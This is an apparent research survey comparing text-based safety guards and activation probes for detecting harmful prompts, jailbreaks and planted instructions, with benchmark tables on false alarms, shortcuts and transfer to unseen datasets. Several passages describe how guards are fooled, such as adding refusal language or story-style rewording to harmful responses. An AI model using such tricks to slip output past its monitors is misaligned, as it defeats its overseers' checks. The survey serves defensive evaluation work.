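Guards also react to alarming words, some far more than others. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested current guards on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". They also used XSTest, including its harmful prompts, and the table gives each guard's F1 score for detecting the harmful ones.

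| Guard | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged | F1 on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72% | 79.9 |
| WildGuard | 23% | 94.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 20% | 90.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 7% | 83.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 88.4 |

WildGuard had the highest F1 of any guard on XSTest but flagged nearly a quarter of the prompts in PHTest. A good score on one set of alarming but harmless prompts is therefore weak evidence that a guard will do well on another. Both versions of Llama Guard rarely flagged PHTest prompts, but they did worse than WildGuard and Qwen3Guard on a public set of real chatbot queries, so they may flag fewer prompts of every kind.

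Lek and colleagues also gave several guards an XSTest prompt, a little at a time, that asks for a fictional character's credit card details. When the words "credit card details" appeared, the guards' estimated probability that the prompt was unsafe jumped to near certainty. Moving the phrase within the prompt could reverse the classification.

*InjecGuard* (2024) pointed out that guards against planted instructions had learned to treat words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues tested the guards on 113 harmless prompts containing such words, then tested them again with the words removed.

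| Guard | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |

The last two columns give the better estimate of the trigger words' effect, because the ordinary prompts differ from the others in more than those words. For ProtectAI's guard, the words explain most of the extra false alarms. LakeraGuard still flagged nearly half of the prompts without the trigger words, so it must have reacted mainly to something else.

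A shortcut can also make a guard miss harm. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that WildGuard's training data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, and that every one of these refusals is labelled harmless. Each label is reasonable, but together they teach a guard to treat the language of refusal as a sign of safety. Adding such language to a harmful response changed WildGuard's verdict far more often than adding neutral sentences did. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe responses were much less affected.

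The style of a response can change a guard's verdict even when nobody is trying to fool the guard. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote responses as stories without changing whether they were harmful. The share of harmful responses missed rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's classifier, 20 for Google's ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. Llama Guard instead flagged more harmless responses. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) also found that paraphrasing alone can switch a guard's verdict between safe and unsafe.

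Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, provide some evidence that guards can be robust to changes in wording. They tested 19 guards that classify whether an agent's next action is safe. Rewording the user's request in English changed each general-purpose guard's verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points more than a trivial change in spacing did. Translating the request had a larger effect, especially on small and specialised guards. But the action stayed the same in every version, and the strongest guard gave identical verdicts without the request. Some of the stability may therefore come from guards relying little on the request.

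Text-based detectors can be made less sensitive to alarming words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a guard that is much smaller than Llama Guard 2 and 3 but beat both on XSTest, with an F1 of 92.9. *HaloGuard 1.0* addresses this sensitivity by including harmless prompts in its training data that use the same vocabulary as harmful ones.

### A probe and a text filter trained on the same data

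A fair comparison must give both kinds of detector the same opportunity to learn a shortcut. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) come close in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, although they detect instructions planted in what an agent reads rather than harmful requests. Their text filter used word counts, with less weight for common words, and the same type of classifier as their probe.

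In the standard dataset for this task, the planted text arrives at predictable points and makes the conversation longer. A classifier using seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98, with no access to the words or the activations. Because the attacks also have distinctive formatting, Kale and Vishwanath tested both detectors on harmless notices in the same format, then retrained them with similar harmless cases added. The figures for the probe are medians over six open-weight models.

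| Measure | Text filter | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless notices flagged, standard training data | 81% | 95% |
| Harmless notices flagged, with harmless cases added | 4% | 11% |
| Successful attacks caught in new applications, threshold from the training applications | 38% | 82% |
| Successful attacks caught in new applications, threshold from the new application | 87% | 74% |

Both detectors learned the formatting shortcut from the standard training data, and both largely lost it when that data changed. This is strong evidence that the false alarms came more from the training examples than from the use of activations. The probe's main advantage was that its threshold carried over better to new applications. With a threshold set on ordinary traffic from the new application, the text filter caught more of the attacks. Kale and Vishwanath did not compare the probe with a trained language-model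 guard, which might have done better than a word count.

### What a word count would have scored

Many studies of probes leave out a word-count baseline, although it takes very little computation. *Safety Beyond the Interface*, a September 2026 study of Llama 3.1 8B, is one example. It trained a six-layer neural network on the last-layer activation and reported F1 scores of 99.1 on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0, a collection of labelled conversations. The study trained and tested within each dataset, so it doesn't show how a probe trained on one dataset would perform on another.

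The score of 99.1 covers only WildJailbreak's plain prompts, not the ones written like jailbreaks. The activations would have added almost nothing if a classifier using only word counts scored 98 on the same prompts, but a great deal if it scored 80. Wang and colleagues' results make a high word-count score plausible, but WildJailbreak is a harder case for word counts than most of their datasets. Its makers had GPT-4 write the plain harmless prompts to superficially resemble harmful ones, though GPT-4 may still have used different stock phrases for the two classes.

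Studies of other datasets don't narrow the range much. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) filtered WildJailbreak's jailbreak-style harmful prompts in rounds, each time discarding the half that a word-count classifier best separated from the harmless ones. This suggests that wording revealed a good deal about which prompts were harmful, but the filter would have discarded half in each round regardless. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), where many harmless conversations shared the vocabulary of harmful ones, a word-cue baseline caught only 18.1% of unsafe conversations and flagged 4.9% of harmless ones.

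A text-based baseline that performs poorly can also strengthen the case for a probe. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compared ways to find unsafe items that a safety classifier had missed. Features of the text caught between 7% and 56% of them, while probes on the classifier's own activations caught between 29% and 81%. The probes led by at least 21.6 percentage points in all six comparisons. They were predicting a classifier's errors, so the result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' findings on harmful prompts. It does show that word counts can't replace activations for every purpose.

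The lower scores on the other two datasets also need a baseline. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of harmful cases, $\pi$, so its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

A classifier that labels every case harmful gets an F1 score of 67 out of 100 if half the cases are harmful and 75 if 60% are, so a score of 83 is less impressive than it sounds. On BeaverTails, part of the shortfall may come from the labels, which describe a question together with its answer. If the same question appears once with a safe answer and once with an unsafe one, a probe that reads only the question must get one of them wrong.

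The study compares its probe with guards using figures for the guards from other papers. On AEGIS 2.0, the probe scored 83.5, compared with 81.9 for WildGuard and 77.3 for Llama Guard 3. But the probe was trained on examples from the same dataset, so some of its lead could come from having learned that dataset's wording and labelling policy. BeaverTails offers a somewhat fairer comparison because BeaverDam, a text-based guard with 7 billion parameters, was also trained on that dataset. BeaverDam scored 89.9, about seven points more than the probe.

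## Performance on datasets left out of training

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, which made shortcuts easy to learn. Training on many datasets should help, but a developer can measure the benefit only by testing on prompts from a source left out of training.

### How the test works

In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher trains on four fifths of the prompts in every dataset and tests on the remaining fifth. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the researcher trains on all datasets but one, tests on that one, and repeats the process until each dataset has been the test set. With datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, the result for dataset $i$ is

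$$\text{accuracy}_i = \text{accuracy of } f_{\text{all except } D_i} \text{ on } D_i$$

To do well on a dataset left out of training, a detector has to rely on what that dataset shares with the training datasets, because it can't have learned shortcuts from the test dataset, such as flagging prompts that begin with "How to".

Many datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so AUC can't be computed on them alone. Researchers therefore pool the scores from all rounds, which means comparing a harmful prompt scored by one detector with a harmless prompt scored by another. If the detectors' scores are on slightly different scales, the pooled AUC falls even when each detector ranks prompts well.

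### Fomin's results

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, applied the test to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious class includes harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password from the model, and instructions planted in emails, tables or tool output. The main probe is linear and uses the last-layer activation at the last token of the user's message.

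| Protected model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports that AUC drops by 8.0 to 16.5 points from cross-validation to testing on a dataset left out of training, but the two AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. For Llama, a random malicious prompt scored below a random harmless one 0.4% of the time under cross-validation and 8.8% of the time with the dataset left out.

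Results varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe flagged 90.8% of AdvBench's harmful requests but only 42.8% of HarmBench's. On one collection of jailbreaks and planted instructions, half of it harmless, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on the same source and 69.1% when it hadn't. On another mixed collection, leaving the source out of training lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

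False alarms varied just as much. The probe flagged 0.4% of Dolly's instructions and 17.4% of emails from the Enron corpus, and the Enron emails accounted for more than 60% of all false alarms on the purely harmless datasets. One plausible reason is that, with Enron left out, nearly all the emails in the training data contained planted instructions, so the probe could have learned to treat any email as suspicious. If so, leaving Enron out for the test created the problem, and an operator could avoid it by including harmless emails in the training data.

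Leaving out one dataset at a time can also make the test too easy. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together instead, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on one had been improving the probe's accuracy on the other. In addition, 10.5% of the prompts, all harmless, are exact duplicates of prompts in another dataset, so copies remain in the training data when only one dataset is left out.

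Performance still dropped on datasets left out of training when researchers used more datasets and more elaborate probes. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used five probe designs, including attention and MultiMax probes, and 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts. The AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design, and accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%.

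### Source and harm in the activations

Fomin also trained a classifier, using the same Llama activations as the probe, to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. Some datasets are easy to recognise, such as one made up of emails that all begin with a subject line and another that pairs every prompt with the same system prompt about a password.

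The probe could therefore have used a prompt's source as a cue, but this result doesn't show that it did. To investigate, Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. If the columns of $U$ are these directions, at right angles to each other and each of length 1, then

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

is the activation without them. Repeating the leave-one-dataset-out test with $h'$ lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02. The probe's weights also overlapped with the source-related directions far more than chance would predict (9.2%, compared with 0.4%).

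If those directions had contained only misleading information about the source, removing them should have improved performance on unfamiliar datasets. The result suggests that some of them help to identify both the source and malicious prompts. Fomin calls this partial overlap and doesn't claim to have proved that the two signals are causally linked.

Such overlap would occur even without any shortcuts. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the test (Fomin merged two of the 18) are entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A direction that represented only harm would help distinguish AdvBench from Dolly, so the procedure would probably remove it and make detection worse. The comparison with random directions is also weak, because 16 random directions out of 4,096 are unlikely to contain much that a classifier uses. The effect varied widely between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on one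 collection of planted instructions and falling by 34.4 on another.

A second experiment used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Fomin trained a probe on these features and looked at the 50 with the largest weights. For each feature $j$, he computed the smallest share of its weight that remained when any one dataset was left out:

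$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

The share was below one half for 14 of the 50 features, which Fomin treats as the sign of a shortcut. A stricter or looser cutoff would give between 7 and 28 shortcuts. But removing all 14 features changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop on unfamiliar datasets.

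Another possible cause is that the malicious prompts differ from one another. A password trick and a request for a bomb recipe have little in common, so a probe could learn to detect one perfectly without shortcuts and still miss the other. Seven standard remedies, including removing the source-related directions and giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

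### Comparison with guards by type of attack

Fomin compared the Llama probe with three text-based detectors, testing the probe only on datasets left out of its training. At a threshold of 0.9, the probe caught 64.7% of direct harmful requests, compared with 97.4% for Llama Guard 3. But it caught 59.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 28.9% for Llama Guard. The false positive rates were 3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for Llama Guard.

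An appendix reports results with the probe's threshold adjusted so that its rate matches each competitor's. The table gives the percentage of each kind of attack caught.

| Detector | False positive rate | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Planted instructions | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 |
| Probe | 0.4 | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
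| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| Probe | 3.0 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 4.4 | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 4.4 | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.4 |

Matching the rates hardly changes the comparison with Llama Guard. The probe compares less well with Prompt Guard, doing worse on three of the four kinds of attack. The paper's introduction nevertheless says that probes beat all three competitors on planted instructions at matched rates. The probe did beat Llama Guard and the prompted judge, but it caught only 20.5%, compared with 37.3% for Prompt Guard. The strictest rate is the most relevant to a service where misuse is rare.

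The judge, which is the same model whose activations the probe reads, caught more of the direct requests, but its results depend heavily on its prompt. On a smaller set of planted instructions and harmless prompts, four versions of the judge's prompt gave recall between 11% and 93%, with false positive rates between 0.5% and 18.9%.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Meta trained Llama Guard to judge whether content is harmful, while Fomin's labels also cover attempts to manipulate the model. According to Microsoft's catalogue entry for Llama Guard 3, comparing guards isn't straightforward because each follows its own policy. A prompt that tries to get a chatbot to reveal a test password, for example, doesn't necessarily break a policy on harmful content, so the guard's 15.2% recall on such prompts is not a serious failing.

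*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tests 33 specialised guards and prompted general models separately on judging content and detecting jailbreaks. The best specialised guards matched the best general models at judging content, with 93% to 96% of harmful cases caught. General models had higher median recall than specialised guards for jailbreaks on three of four datasets. A guard can therefore be excellent at recognising harmful content and still do poorly at detecting jailbreaks.

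The difference in policy doesn't explain all of Llama Guard's trouble with jailbreaks. Fomin's jailbreak category combines about 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak with 1,034 from a collection of multilingual jailbreaks and injections. Llama Guard caught at most 44% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, a figure that assumes it flagged nothing in the second collection and was right not to. The published figures imply that the probe caught at least 55% of them at the same false positive rate.

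Llama Guard may have had an advantage on the direct requests. AdvBench and HarmBench are public, and Fomin had no control over whether Meta trained the guard on them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones to look for such overlap. Accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones for Qwen3Guard, and from 51.1% to 24.8% for Llama Guard 3. Young suspects that the public prompts overlapped with the training data but acknowledges that the results can't prove it.

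For Llama Guard, the drop comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, and the guard passed nearly all of them, but only 10 of the new prompts were harmless. Based on Young's totals, Llama Guard caught 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard's recall, however, fell from about 90% to roughly a third. This may not be due to overlap with the training data, since many of the new prompts were disguised as professional questions. It is also debatable whether some of them are harmful, such as one asking what security mechanisms protect against social engineering.

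Young's results also suggest that Llama Guard 3 is weaker than some other guards on this kind of material. It caught 21.8% of all the harmful prompts, compared with 82.0% for Qwen3Guard and 78.0% for WildGuard. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard also flagged 8% to 9% of harmless prompts, compared with about 3% for Llama Guard, so part of their lead may come from lower flagging thresholds. Fomin didn't test either of them, and the probe might not outperform them on jailbreaks as it did Llama Guard.

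The choice of token lowered the probe's recall on direct requests. When Fomin used the last token of the chat template instead, recall rose from 42.8% to 65.0% on HarmBench and from 90.8% to 97.7% on AdvBench, and the probe flagged slightly fewer harmless prompts overall. Fomin kept the earlier token for the comparison. The later one was much worse at detecting instructions planted in emails, with recall falling from 71.4% to 29.1%. A developer interested only in harmful requests would probably choose the later token and narrow Llama Guard's lead.

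### Text classifiers and unfamiliar attacks

Text classifiers trained specifically to detect planted instructions also performed poorly on Fomin's collection. He tested two, one from ProtectAI and one from Deepset, both built on the same small language model.

| Detector | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Planted instructions | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
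| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 82.4% |

ProtectAI's classifier missed every direct harmful request, which is reasonable for an injection detector, but it also missed 92% of the planted instructions. Deepset's classifier caught nearly all the attacks, but only because it flagged nearly all inputs, including benign ones. Neither classifier would be very useful on traffic that resembled Fomin's datasets.

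*GuardNet* (2026) reports signs that ProtectAI's classifier had memorised some of its material. The classifier scored a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, but on JailbreakBench it did worse than GuardNet's own classifier, whose AUC was only 0.747. JailbreakBench tests for harmful requests rather than injections, so this comparison mixes two tasks. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) found a similar pattern in specialised guards, which recognised some known jailbreaks but sometimes caught almost none of the harmful questions that were asked directly or encoded in an unfamiliar way.

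*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025), a study of a text classifier, appears to contradict these results. The researchers trained the small language model BERT on all but one type of jailbreak and tested it on the missing type, repeating this for five types. The AUC was at least 0.99 each time. The classifier missed 8% of jailbreaks that appeal to ethics, the most distinctive type, compared with 1.7% of jailbreaks in an ordinary test.

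Hawkins and colleagues left types of jailbreak out of training, rather than whole datasets. Nearly all their prompts, harmful and harmless, came from one collection, so a classifier could use any feature that distinguished that collection's jailbreaks from its other prompts. For instance, jailbreaks of different types often mentioned OpenAI. In the ordinary test, a classifier using only weighted word counts reached an AUC of 0.987, so vocabulary alone was nearly enough to identify the jailbreaks. The type labels are also uncertain, because people labelled only a small share of the jailbreaks (10 of them as ethical appeals) and a classifier labelled the rest.

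Fomin left datasets out of training only for classifiers that use activations. His results show that probes lose accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, but not whether a text-based guard trained on the same data would lose less.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar traffic

A detector can also fail on a new dataset because its threshold is wrong for that data. For *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, who have no connection with Zenity, trained linear probes on four small open-weight models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of prompts in the Dolly dataset, but the same thresholds flagged 12% to 20% of the harmless user messages in ToxicChat.

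Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought the false positive rate back to about 5% but reduced recall. Averaged over 12 kinds of jailbreak absent from the probes' training data, recall fell from 88% to 68% for Llama 3 and from 77% to 40% for Vicuna. At a false positive rate of about 1%, recall was between 19% and 42% for the four models, even though the average AUCs were between 0.88 and 0.95.

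The most extreme case was an attack that combines a fixed template with a machine-optimised suffix. On Llama 2, the probe had an AUC of 0.88 for this attack but caught only 0.2% of the prompts at the 5% setting, while a simple filter for improbable token sequences caught all of them with a false positive rate below 1%. The filter did much worse on jailbreaks written in fluent language.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

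A developer may be able to make a probe transfer better by giving the protected model an extra instruction before the probe reads the model's activations. In October 2026, David and Fomin tested this approach, which Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing had tried on GPT-4o the year before. Software adds an instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of the instruction. The software then restores the model's earlier state so that the instruction doesn't affect the reply. The instruction has only 29 tokens, so it adds little computation.

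David and Fomin used 13 datasets, nine of them with malicious prompts, and left each out of training in turn. They measured the AUC for each malicious dataset against the same pool of harmless prompts. The instruction raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 for Qwen 3.5 9B. The AUC improved in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset.

Telling the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, improved the AUC about as much as mentioning malice did, so the improvement in ranking seems to come from asking for any classification at all. David and Fomin don't know why this works.

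The wording of the instruction mattered more at a strict threshold, at least for Llama. The next table gives average recall on the nine malicious datasets at a false positive rate of 1%. The neutral instruction was only to read the message carefully and answer completely.

| Model | No instruction | Neutral instruction | "A" or "B" | "Malicious" or "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 22% | 22% | 51% |
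| Gemma 4 12B | 18% | 36% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 30% | 35% | 34% | 35% |

For Llama, naming the real classes made the probe much better, while the other two instructions made it worse. Adding any instruction produced most of the gain for Gemma and all of the small gain for Qwen. Gemma's neutral figure covers eight of the nine datasets. Recall at such a strict threshold varies a lot between datasets, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

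Probes that combine many tokens usually benefited too, though the best instruction differed between probe designs. Even with the best instruction, the single-token probe still missed about half of the malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets on Llama, and more than half on the other two models.

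## Tests on harmful and harmless requests that sound alike

A matched pair is a harmful and a harmless request with nearly the same topic, wording and form, such as "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?" and "How do I open my own front door without a key?" A detector that reacts to locked doors, or to questions beginning with "How do I", gives both similar scores. To tell them apart, a detector has to respond to the few words that differ.

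### What matching removes and what it leaves

Word counts alone often predict the labels in ordinary datasets. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained a classifier using only word counts on 14 public safety datasets, and its AUC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on each.

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts of ten types and 200 harmful prompts that contrast with them (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). For example, the harmless prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" has the harmful counterpart "How can I kill a person?" Because "kill" appears in both classes, it is a poor clue to whether a prompt is harmful.

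The harmful and harmless prompts in OR-Bench are less closely matched. One part of the benchmark contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that its own moderation classified as safe, and another contains 655 classified as toxic. All of them touch on sensitive topics, but they aren't paired, unlike the prompts in JailbreakBench, which Alotaibi and Ahmed used.

Even when a harmful and a harmless request are well matched, a detector can learn to tell them apart by the few words that differ. If the harmless version usually contains "my own", the detector can learn to pass any request with those words, including "How do I poison my own grandmother?"

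Wu and Wei tried to prevent this when they had Claude write 522,671 pairs. In one, the harmful request asks which printer "turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and the harmless one replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". Software tracked words that appeared too often on one side so that later pairs could use them on the other. By the end, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by 13,896. For "own", the imbalance was 14,815 pairs in the other direction. Further editing reduced these imbalances to 7,377 and 5,988, or between 1% and 1.5% of all pairs. A classifier can still combine many weak clues like these.

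The filters could also create clues. Wu and Wei rejected any pair whose harmful side contained words such as "hack", "illegal" or "steal", so that these words would not reveal which requests were harmful. If the words still appeared on the harmless side, they would indicate that a request was harmless.

### Ranking within pairs and setting a threshold

A detector can rank every harmful request above its own partner and still be unusable. Consider four invented scores:

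| Request | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a neighbour's front door without a key | Yes | 0.9 |
| Opening one's own front door without a key | No | 0.7 |
| Reading a partner's messages in secret | Yes | 0.5 |
| Reading one's own messages on a new phone | No | 0.3 |

The harmful request scores higher than the harmless one in both pairs. But a threshold low enough to flag the request to read messages secretly also flags the request from the person locked out of their own house. The scores depend on topic as well as harm, and requests about locks score higher than requests about messages.

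The AUC reflects this problem because it compares each harmful request with every harmless one. The detector gets three of the four comparisons right, so its AUC is 0.75, even though it ranks every matched pair correctly. Its balanced error (the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate) is at least 25% at every threshold. The threshold matters to an operator because real requests arrive without their partners.

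### Probes on XSTest and OR-Bench

Tsatsos trained linear probes on four base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to act as chat assistants. Each probe used one layer's activations, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. For XSTest, he divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing harmless prompts and their harmful contrasts, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. For OR-Bench, he trained the probes on all of XSTest.

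| Base model | AUC, XSTest | AUC, OR-Bench | Harmful OR-Bench prompts flagged | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |

The best text classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench. The probes beat it on XSTest in all eight groups for all four models, which is good evidence that they responded to more than alarming words.

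This result is weaker evidence for the value of the protected model's activations. The text classifier had to learn everything from about 400 short prompts, so it had little chance of learning that a Python process is a program. The probe could use what the protected model had learned from an enormous amount of text, but a guard built on a language model has the same advantage.

On OR-Bench, the probes' lead fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama the confidence intervals of the two detectors overlapped. Most of the difficulty came from harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When Tsatsos compared the toxic prompts with ordinary instructions instead, every probe had an AUC of at least 0.944, and none flagged more than 3% of the ordinary instructions. He concludes that the probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds. Some errors may come from OR-Bench's labels, which its moderation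 system assigned.

The threshold transferred even worse than the ranking. With the threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's.

Tsatsos mainly asked whether a probe still works after a developer trains its model further. He applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. In the successors, the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

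A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's weight vector, so some of the rotation may not affect it. If rotation by an angle $\theta$ were the only change, and the scores followed simple bell curves, the probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes, or 87% for 30 degrees. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, somewhat more than this formula gives for their angles.

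The ranking therefore held, but false alarms became more frequent. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. An operator who reuses a probe on a successor model should recalibrate its threshold.

### The Entanglement Wall

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on pairs of requests about the same topic, one seeking harmful help and the other seeking help with legitimate work. For example, a security team analysing a malicious program and a criminal adapting it for an attack may use many of the same words.

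The main set has 70 pairs of requests in ten categories. A language model wrote the candidates, with each request 20 to 38 words long, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. He called a request harmful if carrying it out would materially help someone do harm. Dangerous vocabulary alone did not make a request harmful, and authorisation counted only if the request mentioned it. He has not published the requests, because some contain sensitive instructions, so outsiders can't check how well the pairs match.

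Schwarz trained a probe on each of five open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The probe takes the highest value of each activation across the prompt's tokens, then projects the result onto the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. He set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to the matched pairs and to a broad test of 320 other AdvBench requests and XSTest's 250 harmless prompts.

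| Protected model | AUC, broad test | AUC, matched pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 100% | 97.1% |
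| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 94.3% | 68.6% |

The last two columns cover the matched pairs. The probes usually scored the harmful request higher than its partner, but they also flagged most of the legitimate requests. Choosing a new threshold on some pairs and testing it on the rest still left a balanced error of 23% to 33%. As in the four-score example, the scores vary so much from pair to pair that no common threshold works well.

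The same probes had flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but the broad test was easier than it looks. Classifiers using only words or character sequences, trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca examples, reached AUCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on it. In Tsatsos's test, which compared XSTest's harmless prompts with XSTest's own harmful contrasts, the best text classifier reached only 0.728. XSTest is therefore much easier when the harmful prompts come from another dataset.

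Topic probably explains part of the high scores for legitimate requests, but length may also contribute. The paired requests are longer than questions like the one about the Python process, and taking maximum values over more tokens can shift a probe's score.

Schwarz also trained three other kinds of classifier on the same activations. They flagged far fewer of the harmless requests (0% to 21%) but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. At these thresholds, changing the type of classifier mostly replaced false alarms with missed harmful requests.

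### Better training examples

Changing the training data made a larger difference. The next table gives the AUC on the 70 pairs, as a range where Schwarz tested several protected models. Detectors trained on matched pairs were tested on pairs not used in their training.

| Detector | Training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.535 |
| Character sequences | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.567 |
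| Main probe | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.701–0.860 |
| Logistic regression probe | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.799–0.893 |
| Probe corrected for ordinary variation | 3,008 requests in 43 categories | 0.945–0.974 |
| Word counts | Matched pairs | 0.955 |
| Character sequences | Matched pairs | 0.954 |
| Text embeddings from a small language model | Matched pairs | 0.908 |
| Logistic regression probe | Matched pairs | 0.986–0.995 |

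When trained on the AdvBench and Alpaca examples, the text classifiers did barely better than guessing, and the probes did clearly better. When trained on matched pairs, classifiers using word counts did nearly as well as the probes, so the pairs must still contain wording clues that the classifiers could learn from a few dozen examples. Perhaps the legitimate requests often mention reviewing or preventing something.

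The probes' very high scores after matched training may partly reflect the same clues. But when Schwarz applied the probes trained on these pairs to two other sets of 120 and 217 pairs, their AUC was between 0.930 and 0.982, so they had learned more than patterns specific to one set. The sets share a reviewer and a labelling rule, so requests written by someone else might be harder to classify.

Schwarz also tested whether adding activations improved a prediction that already used the text. It did not, and AUC fell by 0.002 to 0.005. This result is hard to reconcile with the probes' lead in the table, so it is unclear how much information the activations added beyond the wording of these pairs.

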